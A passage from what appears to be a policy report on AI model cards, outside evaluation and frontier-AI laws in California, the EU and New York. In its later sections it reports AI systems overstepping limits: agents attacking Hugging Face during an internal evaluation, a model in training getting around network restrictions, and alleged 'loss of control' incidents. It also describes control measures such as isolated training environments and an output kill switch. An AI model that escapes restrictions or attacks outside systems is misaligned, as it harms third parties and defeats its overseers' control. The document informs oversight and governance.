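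The critics are right that the assessors don't have employee-like access. A suspicious employee could look through old messages and ask a colleague what had happened, but an assessor has to know in advance whom to ask for. Still, the assessors can examine training data and unreleased models, which readers of a model card cannot. The programme's access seems closer to Brundage and colleagues' second level than its scope does. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

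### Legal duties in California, the European Union and New York

The main laws require developers to assess and report severe risks, but they leave the design of the tests largely to the developer.

| Law | Dates | Tests | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
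| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | Under the Code, use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Close to California's approach | Close to California's approach |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing those risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

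SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Much of what a modern model card reports therefore goes beyond what the law requires. A developer could comply without reporting on over-refusal, stereotypes or how its model responds to someone with an eating disorder. It could also comply without hiring outside testers, since it only has to disclose how far it used them, including if it used none.

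SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or the public, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule may matter more than the list of required contents, because it gives companies a reason to check their published claims against their internal results.

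Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies among the possible evaluation methods, and covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

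Developers that sign the Code agree to have independent outside evaluators test such a model. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions leave room for judgment. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming of Opus 5 on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5, reasoning that resembles the first exception.

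Signatories send their full report to the EU's AI Office, including random samples of the inputs and outputs from their tests. They are only required to publish a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators may therefore see the sample questions that Reed and colleagues could not find in any public report. Keeping the samples private addresses concerns about misuse and commercial secrecy, but outside researchers still can't check the method. Partnership on AI similarly complains that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure.

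New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's SB 53, but lawmakers amended it to bring the two closer. One difference is that New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Companies have begun to organise their documents around these duties. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and said that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The framework's sources for a risk assessment include model evaluations, outside research, market analyses and monitoring after release. Using several sources is sensible, since no single test can establish how risky a model is, but it also gives the company wide discretion over how much a bad score counts.

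The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. A duty to follow a published framework does little to constrain a developer if the framework contains no specific commitments.

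In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Lawsuits can bring out internal records that no developer would put in a model card.

### Revised cards and reviews before release

Developers can change a card after publishing it. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after releasing it, and the Astra card after six days. The Astra revision added important caveats about the model's good behaviour, so the original version is more optimistic than the current one. OpenAI lists the revisions in a change log, which is good practice. Anyone who quotes a score from a card should record the version's date, especially for a purchase or a legal decision.

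A bigger problem is that a card comes out with the model, but a model can do damage earlier, while it is still in training or when only the company's staff can use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

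OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases. It has also cut its training environments off from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. One reason the post gives for this caution is that a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

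Outsiders have little way to check these earlier reviews. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency-services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but it doesn't require them to publish the summaries. Apollo's reports should cover some of OpenAI's internal use. If a company decides not to release a model because of what its tests found, it may never publish a card for that model, even though those results could be the ones other developers most need to read.
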